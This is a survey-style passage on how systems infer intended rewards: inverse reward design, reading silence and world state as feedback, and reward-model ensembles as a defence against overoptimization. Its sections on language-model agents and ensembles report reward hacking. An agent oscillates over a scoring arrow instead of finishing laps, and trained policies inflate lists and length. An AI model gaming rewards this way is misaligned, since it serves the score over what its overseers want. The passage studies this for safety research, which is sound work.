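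Every method did worse with the classifier. A test map has several lava squares, and there was a fair chance that the classifier would mistake at least one for the target. The inference was also harder because the classifier's labels are not a weighted sum of the readings. It required finding weights that roughly reproduced the behaviour resulting from those labels, and estimating how uncertain those weights were.

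The Lavaland experiments compared inverse reward design only with robots that took the reward literally. Since the unfamiliar terrain was always lava, a simple rule against entering anything unfamiliar might have worked just as well. Inverse reward design should do better than that rule when the unfamiliar thing is a new arrangement of dirt and grass, because the posterior already covers both, but the experiments didn't test this.

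### What else could the designer have written?

People read each other's words in a similar way. If Alice tells Bob that she ate some of the cookies, he concludes that she didn't eat them all, although "some" is literally true either way. The study of such inferences is called *pragmatics*. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains this example with a three-step model. A literal listener considers only what words mean. A speaker picks words that would lead the literal listener to the truth. A pragmatic listener then asks what would have made the speaker choose those words over others.

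Suppose there were three cookies, Alice ate at least one, and she tells Bob she ate either "some" or "all" of them. A literal listener who hears "some" gives one, two and three a probability of one third each, and one who hears "all" is certain of three. If Alice chooses each word in proportion to the probability a literal listener would then give the true number, she says "some" only a quarter of the time after eating all three, but always after eating one or two, because "all" would be false. If Bob hears "some" and takes this into account, his probability that she ate all three is 0.25/(1 + 1 + 0.25), or 11%, compared with 33% for the literal listener.

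In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written is the literal listener. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two kinds of inference are equivalent if the listener knows which situations the speaker has in mind. In the paper's simulations, a listener who wrongly assumed that advice about one situation was meant for many did worse than a literal listener. A robot could make the same mistake if it believed Alice had designed her reward for maps with lava.

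*How to talk so AI will learn* tested the idea on people. Playing mushroom guides, 99 participants gave tourists 2,772 pieces of advice, each either naming a mushroom to pick or stating the value of a feature such as "blue". Each tourist would visit a patch that the guide could see, and sometimes one or three others that the guide couldn't. Participants mostly named a mushroom when only the visible patch mattered, and described features otherwise. A simulated listener that took the advice literally averaged 0.79 points per choice in future patches. One that jointly inferred the guide's values and how many patches the guide had in mind averaged 0.94. Two listeners that each assumed a fixed number of patches averaged 0.83 and 0.91.

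Sumers and colleagues also found that their model of the speaker was slightly wrong. It predicted that guides would exaggerate when that led tourists to better mushrooms, but participants regularly chose true descriptions instead. Similarly, a reward designer who writes −3 for grass may mean −3, and a method that uses only the resulting behaviour would discard that information.

### A separate reward for each environment

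Designers usually want one reward that works everywhere, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a different reward for each environment. The system then treats every one of them as evidence about a single intended reward θ:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

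Each factor is the observation model from inverse reward design, applied to one environment. Suppose Alice writes a second reward for the map with the lava shortcut, and that reward sends the robot on the detour. If β is 1 and equal numbers of possible rewards lead to each route, the probability that lava should score −10 rises from one third to 98%. She doesn't have to think about grass, because that map has none.

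Ratner and colleagues ran one study with 30 people using a grid world and another with 60 using a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a path the researchers showed them. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants found the process much easier.

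Some of that improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the task. To check, the researchers also applied the inference to the single rewards. In the grid-world study, this reduced the regret from single rewards, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

The advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The trade-offs were trivial with only two types, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. Separate rewards saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

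People finished sooner when many different rewards produced the right path, but their answers gave less information about the intended reward and led to more regret elsewhere. The studies also left out a hard part of real design, because participants were shown the right behaviour and didn't have to decide what it was.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula for separate rewards multiplies the evidence from each environment, which is correct only if the designer's errors are independent. Suppose Alice misjudges grass for the same reason on five maps like the first one. Each reward multiplies the odds in favour of her mistake by 8.2, so together the five multiply them by about 38,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of errors is simple and leaves out systematic biases.

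The prior also has to include the intended reward, or something close to it, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Restricting the hypotheses to weighted sums of features can exclude the intended reward by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that senses terrain only as red, green and blue values. If lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green, any weighted sum gives the target the combined score of lava and grass. If lava scores −10 and grass −1, the target scores −11. No weighted sum can therefore make the robot seek the target while avoiding both lava and grass.

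The method does not require linearity, though. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which lets the system ask the designer follow-up questions, accepts any set of intended rewards for which Bayesian inference is feasible. Planning time is a harder constraint to remove. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which uses related inference for simulated driving, reports that planning for each candidate greatly slows its method.

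*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers some support for the picture of a designer who picks a reward for the behaviour it produces. It covers eight papers whose researchers explained, when asked, how they had designed their rewards. In all eight, they had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the system drove acceptably. Such a reward is good evidence of what the researchers wanted in the situations they watched, but weak evidence of what they wanted in any others.

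But sometimes a written reward produces bad behaviour even in the environment it was written for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) mentions a reward for high average speed, meant to improve traffic flow, that could lead cars to block motorway on-ramps. Inverse reward design assumes that the behaviour a reward produces in its original environment is roughly what the designer wanted, so it would tend to infer that the designer wanted blocked on-ramps. This assumption fails in all the paper's benchmarks.

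Their alternative keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \tilde r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

People compare the behaviour that the current reward produces with that of a reference policy. Where the written reward already agrees with their choices, training keeps the correction *g* close to zero. Where it disagrees, training lowers the score of the behaviour they rejected rather than raising the score of the one they preferred. The method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch on every benchmark, with far fewer comparisons, although the preferences in these tests came from a formula rather than from people.

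Designers can also be wrong about the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has the switches mixed up. They argue that no single reward can satisfy the supervisor in both the imagined environment and the real one, which would rule out inverse reward design. Their example seems to depend on rewarding the choice of switch, since a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both environments.

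A narrower version of the objection still holds. If the supervisor rewards pressing a particular switch, the robot has to interpret that reward using the environment the supervisor imagined. If it uses the real environment, it will conclude that the supervisor wanted the unsafe state.

Even when every assumption holds, a cautious robot misses rewards. The posterior gives +10 the same probability as −10, but a robot that plans for the worst acts only on the −10. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it will avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Their experiments couldn't measure how much reward this loses, because Lavaland contained nothing that was both unfamiliar and good.

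### Language models as designers and readers

Inverse reward design has rarely been used directly with language models, and recent work mostly uses the models to write rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model proposes reward code, a training program tries it out, and the model revises the code. (The paper uses IRD to mean *iterative* reward design.) *RDA* (2026) similarly searches for a reward that makes the trained policy follow an instruction. These methods search for a better reward to optimize, without inferring what else a reward might have meant.

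The results suggest the question is still worth asking. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Automated design could even make inverse reward design easier to apply, because the software can record exactly which environments it tried a reward in, which human designers seldom do.

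The most similar method for language models is probably the one in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which infers what a model's training rewarded. It compares the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original, and computes a posterior over rewards that could explain the difference. Training the original model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the real reward. However, the method starts from a model's behaviour, not from a reward that somebody wrote.

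Language models use context to interpret ordinary instructions. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models received building instructions with details missing. When the speaker expected them to fill the gaps from context, a GPT model did so 98% of the time, a Claude model 92.4% and a Gemini model 88.8%. When the speaker often meant the words literally, and feedback had suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong, the GPT model still chose that reading 79% of the time and the Gemini model 70%, while the Claude model's rate stayed at 92.4%.

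Language models also have information about lava that the robot in the example lacked. Alice's reward gives no evidence about lava, so the inference depends on the prior. A model that starts with a high probability that people dislike lava should therefore do much better than one that gives −10, 0 and +10 equal probability. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models from 2025 on small text-based grid games without explaining the rules. GPT-5-mini recognized squares marked "L" as lava, although it sometimes walked into them after misjudging its own position.

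Recognizing hazards did not stop the models from exploiting flawed rewards. In a boat-racing game that gave points for crossing arrows in the right direction, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow instead of completing laps. Telling a Qwen model that the goal was to complete laps raised its lap-completion score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models with the points as the reward, they learned the same back-and-forth trick, and their lap-completion scores ended near zero.

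## What can a system conclude from what people leave unsaid?

Alice's reward gave no evidence about lava because she had never thought about it. Silence during training is harder to interpret. A person who gives no feedback might be satisfied, waiting for a success to praise, or out of the room. Bayes' rule applies to silence as it does to any other label, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the silence was under one hypothesis than under the other.

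Suppose a trainer who sees every action stays silent after 80% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. Each silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by 8. If there is instead an even chance at each step that nobody is watching, silence follows 90% of right actions (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 55% of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

Repeated silences add up only if the trainer's absences are independent. If the trainer looks away at random, five silences after the same action multiply the odds that it was right by about 12. But if there is an even chance that the trainer left before the session began, five silences multiply those odds by only 1.3, which is less than a single silence would. A long silence is mostly evidence that the trainer is absent, because a trainer who was there would probably have said something by then, even about a right action.

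### Learning a trainer's habits

Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore the rest, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did the wrong thing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built algorithms that reason in this way. In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they think is right, and μ₋ after one they think is wrong. This gives

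$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

With ε at 5%, silence means different things under different strategies:

| Trainer's strategy | μ₊ | μ₋ | What one silence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards right actions, ignores wrong ones | 0.1 | 0.9 | "Wrong", by about 6 to 1 |
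| Punishes wrong actions, ignores right ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | "Right", by about 6 to 1 |
| Comments on both | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |

An explicit reward or punishment shifts the odds by 19 to 1 under all three.

The simpler algorithm, SABL, needs a developer to specify the strategy. The other, I-SABL, infers it from situations in which explicit feedback has already established the right action. If the trainer rewarded right actions there and ignored wrong ones, silence elsewhere probably means "wrong". I-SABL starts with a guess at what the trainer wants, works out which values of μ₊ and μ₋ would explain the feedback so far, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest

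$$a\,(n_{\text{reward}} - n_{\text{punish}}) + b\,n_{\text{silence}}$$

where each *n* counts how often that response followed the action. The weight *b* is positive if this trainer's silences seem to follow right actions, and negative if they seem to follow wrong ones.

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, the volunteers mostly rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in six they mainly punished wrong moves. Many volunteers came from dog-training groups, which probably explains the pattern. When paid online workers trained the same dog, they responded to both kinds of move in 85% of sessions. A system that had learned from the volunteers to treat silence as a sign of error would have inferred too much from the workers' silence.

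In one study, where 26 people finished at least one session, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, against 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Nearly all of them had some experience of training dogs, so the gain could be smaller with people who comment on everything. Other differences between the algorithms also mattered. In an earlier study, the version of SABL that ignored silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while two algorithms that averaged feedback as a numerical score did so in 17% and 19%.

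Ignoring silence slows learning but is fairly safe, while misreading it can be worse than having no feedback at all. In simulations with a trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed about 76 steps and 15 explicit comments to identify the goal in a grid world. SABL needed 191 steps and 37 comments if it ignored silence, and 51 steps and 11 comments if the developer had specified the trainer's strategy correctly. If the developer had specified the opposite strategy, SABL failed to learn the goal in most runs because it counted every silent approval as a complaint.

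People also change how they give feedback. In about 15% of sessions in the first study, the trainer's strategy differed between the first half and the second. One participant began by rewarding every right move, then rewarded only some of them as the dog improved, so silence gradually stopped meaning "wrong". Loftin and colleagues' algorithms assume a fixed strategy and would miss this change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) treats such changes as normal, since people's feedback depends on how the learner is behaving, and they tend to praise it less once it does well.

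Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing with trainers on what silence means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval, and others that it would take silence as disapproval. The agent did well when its interpretation matched what the trainers had been told. But such an agreement doesn't help when the trainer isn't paying attention.

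### Conversations that nobody rates

Chatbot users have usually agreed to no such convention, and a thumbs-up button is easy to ignore. When users rarely give feedback, a system can infer almost nothing from a missing rating. Suppose that 1% of satisfied users press thumbs up, 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs down, and nobody else rates anything. A conversation then goes unrated 99% of the time if the user was satisfied and 97% of the time if they weren't, a ratio of 1.02. It would take about 100 independent unrated conversations to provide as much evidence as one silence from the attentive trainer.

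The ratings that users do give can mislead. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, 1% of satisfied users press thumbs up, and 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs down. A thousand conversations would then produce eight thumbs up and six thumbs down, so only 57% of ratings would be positive. The same ratings would result if just 20% of users were satisfied, 4% of them pressed thumbs up, and 0.75% of dissatisfied users pressed thumbs down. More ratings of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases. A developer would have to find out who rates conversations, for example by asking a random sample of users and hoping that most of them answer.

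What people do next is also evidence. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) looks for feedback in conversations with chatbots already in use. Someone who rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer. Someone who stops replying may have got what they needed or given up. Robots have the same difficulty interpreting gestures. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots can learn from people, describes someone putting aside an object a robot has just handed them. This suggests it was the wrong object at that moment, but they might want it a minute later.

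### What people leave in place

People who give no feedback at all still leave evidence in their surroundings. If a vase has stood in a busy hallway for a year, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an algorithm. A robot sees only the current state of a room, *s*₀, and asks how likely a person with each candidate reward θ would have been to leave it like that:

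$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose Alice has crossed a hallway five times. There are two equally short routes, and one goes through a vase. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would pick a route at random each time, and the vase would survive with probability 1/32. If she did mind, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase therefore favours "she minds" by nearly 32 to 1. We can infer little about whether she likes the carpet, which would look the same either way.

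Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. The robot walked around the vase when it was told only to go to a door. A robot that avoided changing anything would have done that too, but it would have failed where people want things to change. In one world, the robot had no instructions and saw two apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and gave the train the second battery when it needed one. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because that would explain the missing battery almost as well.

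The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase, so it avoided the vase too. This was the right action, but the robot inferred it from detours Alice had never made.

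As with the silent trainer, the robot has to know how much opportunity the person had to act. If it overestimates how long Alice has been in the room, it takes the intact vase as stronger evidence that she cares about the vase. But two apples then seem like very few for that much time, so the robot concludes that she isn't interested in apples. The method also misses anything people value but didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite what people do.

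These experiments relied on hand-written features and worlds small enough for the system to consider every possible past. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to learn the features and to simulate backwards from the present. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance in roughly the same way. It didn't always beat a much simpler method that rewards states resembling the snapshot. Given one snapshot of the cheetah running backwards, the simple method scored about 12,400 and the full system 5,700. On balancing a pole, the simple method scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full system 303.

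Lindner and colleagues also point out that Bob's messy room doesn't show how clean he wants it, because he may have been too busy to tidy up.

### Indifference or inattention?

Demonstrations raise the same question as Bob's room. Someone might show a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table several times. They keep the cup upright every time, but sometimes pass close to a laptop and sometimes stay far from it. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the coffee. If they do care, distance to the laptop is an *underspecified feature*, something that matters to them but that their feedback did not convey.

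Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why the demonstrations can't settle this. They model the chance of a person demonstrating path τ as

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where φᵢ measures feature *i* along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ appears. Someone who doesn't care (θᵢ = 0) and someone who cares but isn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0) therefore give the same demonstrations, however many the robot collects. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes both to be indifferent.

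Their method works in five steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares each variance with those from simulated demonstrations, some of which pursued that feature and some of which ignored it. The comparison matters because a large variance for one feature may be normal for another.
3. Using Bayes' rule, it finds the most probable set of ignored features. A language model has already removed those that a typical person wouldn't consider important for the task, such as distance to a fork.
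4. It tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
5. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, but gives each set a high β only for the features the person was presumably attending to at the time.

The variance test in steps 1 and 2 detects that people ignored a feature but doesn't show why. The system has to infer the reason from what the language model predicts people care about and from the new demonstrations. The test would also be unreliable for a laptop that always sat in a far corner, because its distance would vary little whether or not anyone was thinking about it.

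In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations and asked for up to five more. Asking about the features it had detected generally produced better rewards than asking about random ones, and came close to what it could achieve if it were told which features had been ignored. The benefit was small when the ignored feature was height above the table, because paths that scored well on the other features often scored well on height too.

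Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current attempt first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, as a fraction of the range of possible scores:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in score |
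|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its current attempt | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, though all three changes were small. Most of the advantage seems to come from step 5. Without the separate weights, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weights, they no longer differed significantly.

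The participants' behaviour suggests why the weights mattered. When the robot asked them to focus on its distance from a person, the distances from the laptop in their demonstrations were over three times as spread out as when it gave no explanation. They had relaxed about everything the robot hadn't mentioned. A system that weighted all the demonstrations equally would infer that they didn't care about the laptop, which is the mistake the method is meant to correct.

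The study did not test whether the robot can tell indifference from inattention in real people, because the researchers had told every participant to care about all four features. The explanation always named the correct feature, but participants understood it differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the behaviour as well as naming the feature, and asking whether the feature matters to them before collecting more demonstrations.

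## What can disagreement among reward models reveal?

The robot that asked about the laptop could check each feature on a short list for signs that it had been neglected, but a chatbot's reward model has no such list. It gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether other reward models would fit the same data.

Developers can find some of those rivals by training an *ensemble*, which is several reward models trained on the same comparisons but started from different random numbers. The models should give similar scores where the comparisons settle a question, but may differ where they don't.

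The ensemble then serves as a rough substitute for the posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats each model's score as a sample from a distribution over possible rewards, and the variance of the scores as the uncertainty. The substitute is rough because the ensemble's members are chosen using random numbers rather than Bayes' rule. If training almost always produces a model that rewards passing the tests, five such models will agree with each other, and none will represent the hypothesis "they want programs that work".

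### Combining the scores

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The mean picks B, while the minimum and the variance penalty pick A. Which choice is better depends on why model 3 disagrees. If model 3 scored a good answer too low, using the minimum rejects an answer worth nearly 5. If B contains a trick that wrongly raised the other two models' scores, using the mean rewards that trick.

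For a single choice between two answers, averaging the reward models' scores is the natural rule, because it picks the answer with the higher expected reward. The argument for caution is that training a policy amounts to searching a huge number of answers for high scores, which turns up overrated answers far more often than underrated ones.

The variance penalty needs a weight, λ, which the table sets to 0.5:

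$$R(x) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(x) - \lambda\, \text{variance}_i\, R_i(x)$$

In this example, any λ above about 0.09 results in choosing A. At λ = 1, B scores −1.1, below all three models' ratings of it.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate or are limits of one formula:

$$\tilde R(x) = -\tau \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i(x)/\tau}\right)$$

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the low scores, but faces a larger penalty the further the result departs from the ensemble's own distribution. τ sets the strength of the penalty. When τ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. At τ = 10, B leads A 3.2 to 3.0, and at τ = 5, A leads 3.0 to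 2.9. The exact formula never goes below the lowest score.

Caution is a choice that Bayesian reasoning doesn't require. Hahami and colleagues also give a standard Bayesian derivation that leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises an answer's score. The variance is also hard to estimate in practice. With five models, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true value, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models.

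If the trick also inflates model 3's score for B, no choice of rule helps. With scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.9 from the three models, B ranks first under the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

### The first tests on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language models. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts instead. The researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, using identical data but different random seeds within each ensemble. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

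Coste and colleagues then optimized against the ensemble in two ways, *best-of-n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, a chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They used up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

With a single reward model, the gold score often rose at first and then fell while the reward model's own score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimization*. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores eliminated overoptimization, but using the mean score did not when the labels were noisy.

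In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop overoptimization, and that made the chatbot noticeably worse.

These results are encouraging, but the only errors in the labels were random. A systematic error, such as favoring confident answers, would have affected all five models in the same way.

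### Models that match until someone optimizes against them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they read. They then trained each model as a reward model five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing factually accurate news summaries. This produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

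The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones correctly predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't.

The same experiment shows how much of a high score is peculiar to one reward model. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.2 points when the model used to pick them also scored them. The gain was 2.0 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.7 when scored by models from other runs. Nearly a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when the scoring model had different pretraining. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, as the policy moved away from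 the kind of text that people had compared.

Eisenstein and colleagues had to make the reward models' scores comparable before combining them. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so one model could add 10 points to every answer to some prompt and fit the data equally well. Its score would then never be the minimum. To prevent this, they added a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair summing to roughly zero.

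They compared single models with ensembles of five, using the mean. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model:

| What picked the answer | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

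The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it might have shared the ensemble's mistakes. The researchers also evaluated the answers with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Its judgments also favored the ensembles' answers, but they revealed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's judgments did.

The choice of rule made little difference here, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found the mean riskier with noisy labels, perhaps partly because they searched up to 12,500 answers, compared with 64 here.

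Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's replies contained one. People had preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries, and training doubled their length. The news summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims contains fewer errors.

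Ensembles miss such hacks because their members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extend the same trend far from the training data. If slightly longer responses are slightly better, each model may score much longer ones much higher. Pretraining can also leave lasting biases in a reward model, and using different pretraining seeds doesn't remove the biases that come from the text collection. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists similar error patterns among members as the reason ensembles can't eliminate reward hacking.

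### Why a shared error leaves no trace

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this limit exact. Suppose model *j* misjudges an answer by *c* + *u*ⱼ, where *c* is an error that all *J* models share and *u*ⱼ is the model's own. If these errors are independent of each other,

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

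Adding models shrinks the second part of the error but does not change Var(*c*). Disagreement depends only on *u*, so it contains no information about *c*.

No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every reply with a list were worth one point less than it is, and every model overrated lists by one point more than it does now, the scores would be exactly the same. Similarly, no number of labels can reveal that the raters are all wrong in the same direction.

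When models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, *J* of them reduce error as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In tests that drew on five models from three families, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth less than two. The estimate may be too low, though. The researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake that all the others share.

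They also had five judges pick among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 mathematics problems. Picking by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges averaged. No other rule did reliably better. Yet about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key. Afrin and Shihab show that if that evidence is noisy, two outside measures with independent errors can be used to separate the noise from the models' shared error. Such measures are hard to find where nobody can check the answer. Two outside judges ranked answers to mathematics problems fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21).

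### Is the uncertainty calibrated?

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match people's choices, so that people choose about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of winning. Penalizing answers the model is uncertain about only makes sense if it is more often wrong about them. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that ensemble disagreement predicted error only weakly, even in the best case. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a suspected cause is that all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model.

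A prediction of 50% can also mean either that people are evenly split or that the model is uncertain about what they prefer. More labels would help only in the second case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable for the ambiguity in people's preferences and another for the model's uncertainty about what matters in general. Ordinary labels make this distinction harder to learn. Hahami and colleagues point out that such labels record only which answer won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference can look identical in training.

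Training five full reward models costs about five times as much as training one, and pretraining five language models costs far more. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four cheaper methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Several small scoring networks on top of one fixed language model | Spread of their scores |
| Several sets of small adjustments to one language model | Spread of the adjusted models' scores |
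| One model run repeatedly with random parts of its final layer's input switched off | Spread of the scores across runs |
| One Bayesian scoring layer on top of a fixed language model | A formula based on the training comparisons |

The formula in the last row is

$$u(x) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where *z* lists the language model's internal features for an answer, and *H* summarizes how those features differed within the training comparisons. Uncertainty is high when an answer combines features in a way that the comparisons rarely tested. This needs only one model, but it can't flag an answer as unusual if the language model's features make it look ordinary.

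The researchers trained each version on about 62,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a separate collection. No method was consistently best. When the language model was fixed, starting from one already trained to score answers helped a great deal. The second and third methods needed so much computing power that the researchers tried them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, while they tried the others on models with up to 32 billion.

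For the two model sizes the researchers examined in detail, calibration on RewardBench was reasonable, with predicted probabilities off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The upper and lower bounds missed by less than 1 point, but that measure counts an error only when the true frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would also do well. Larger models gained less than expected on the study's combined score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

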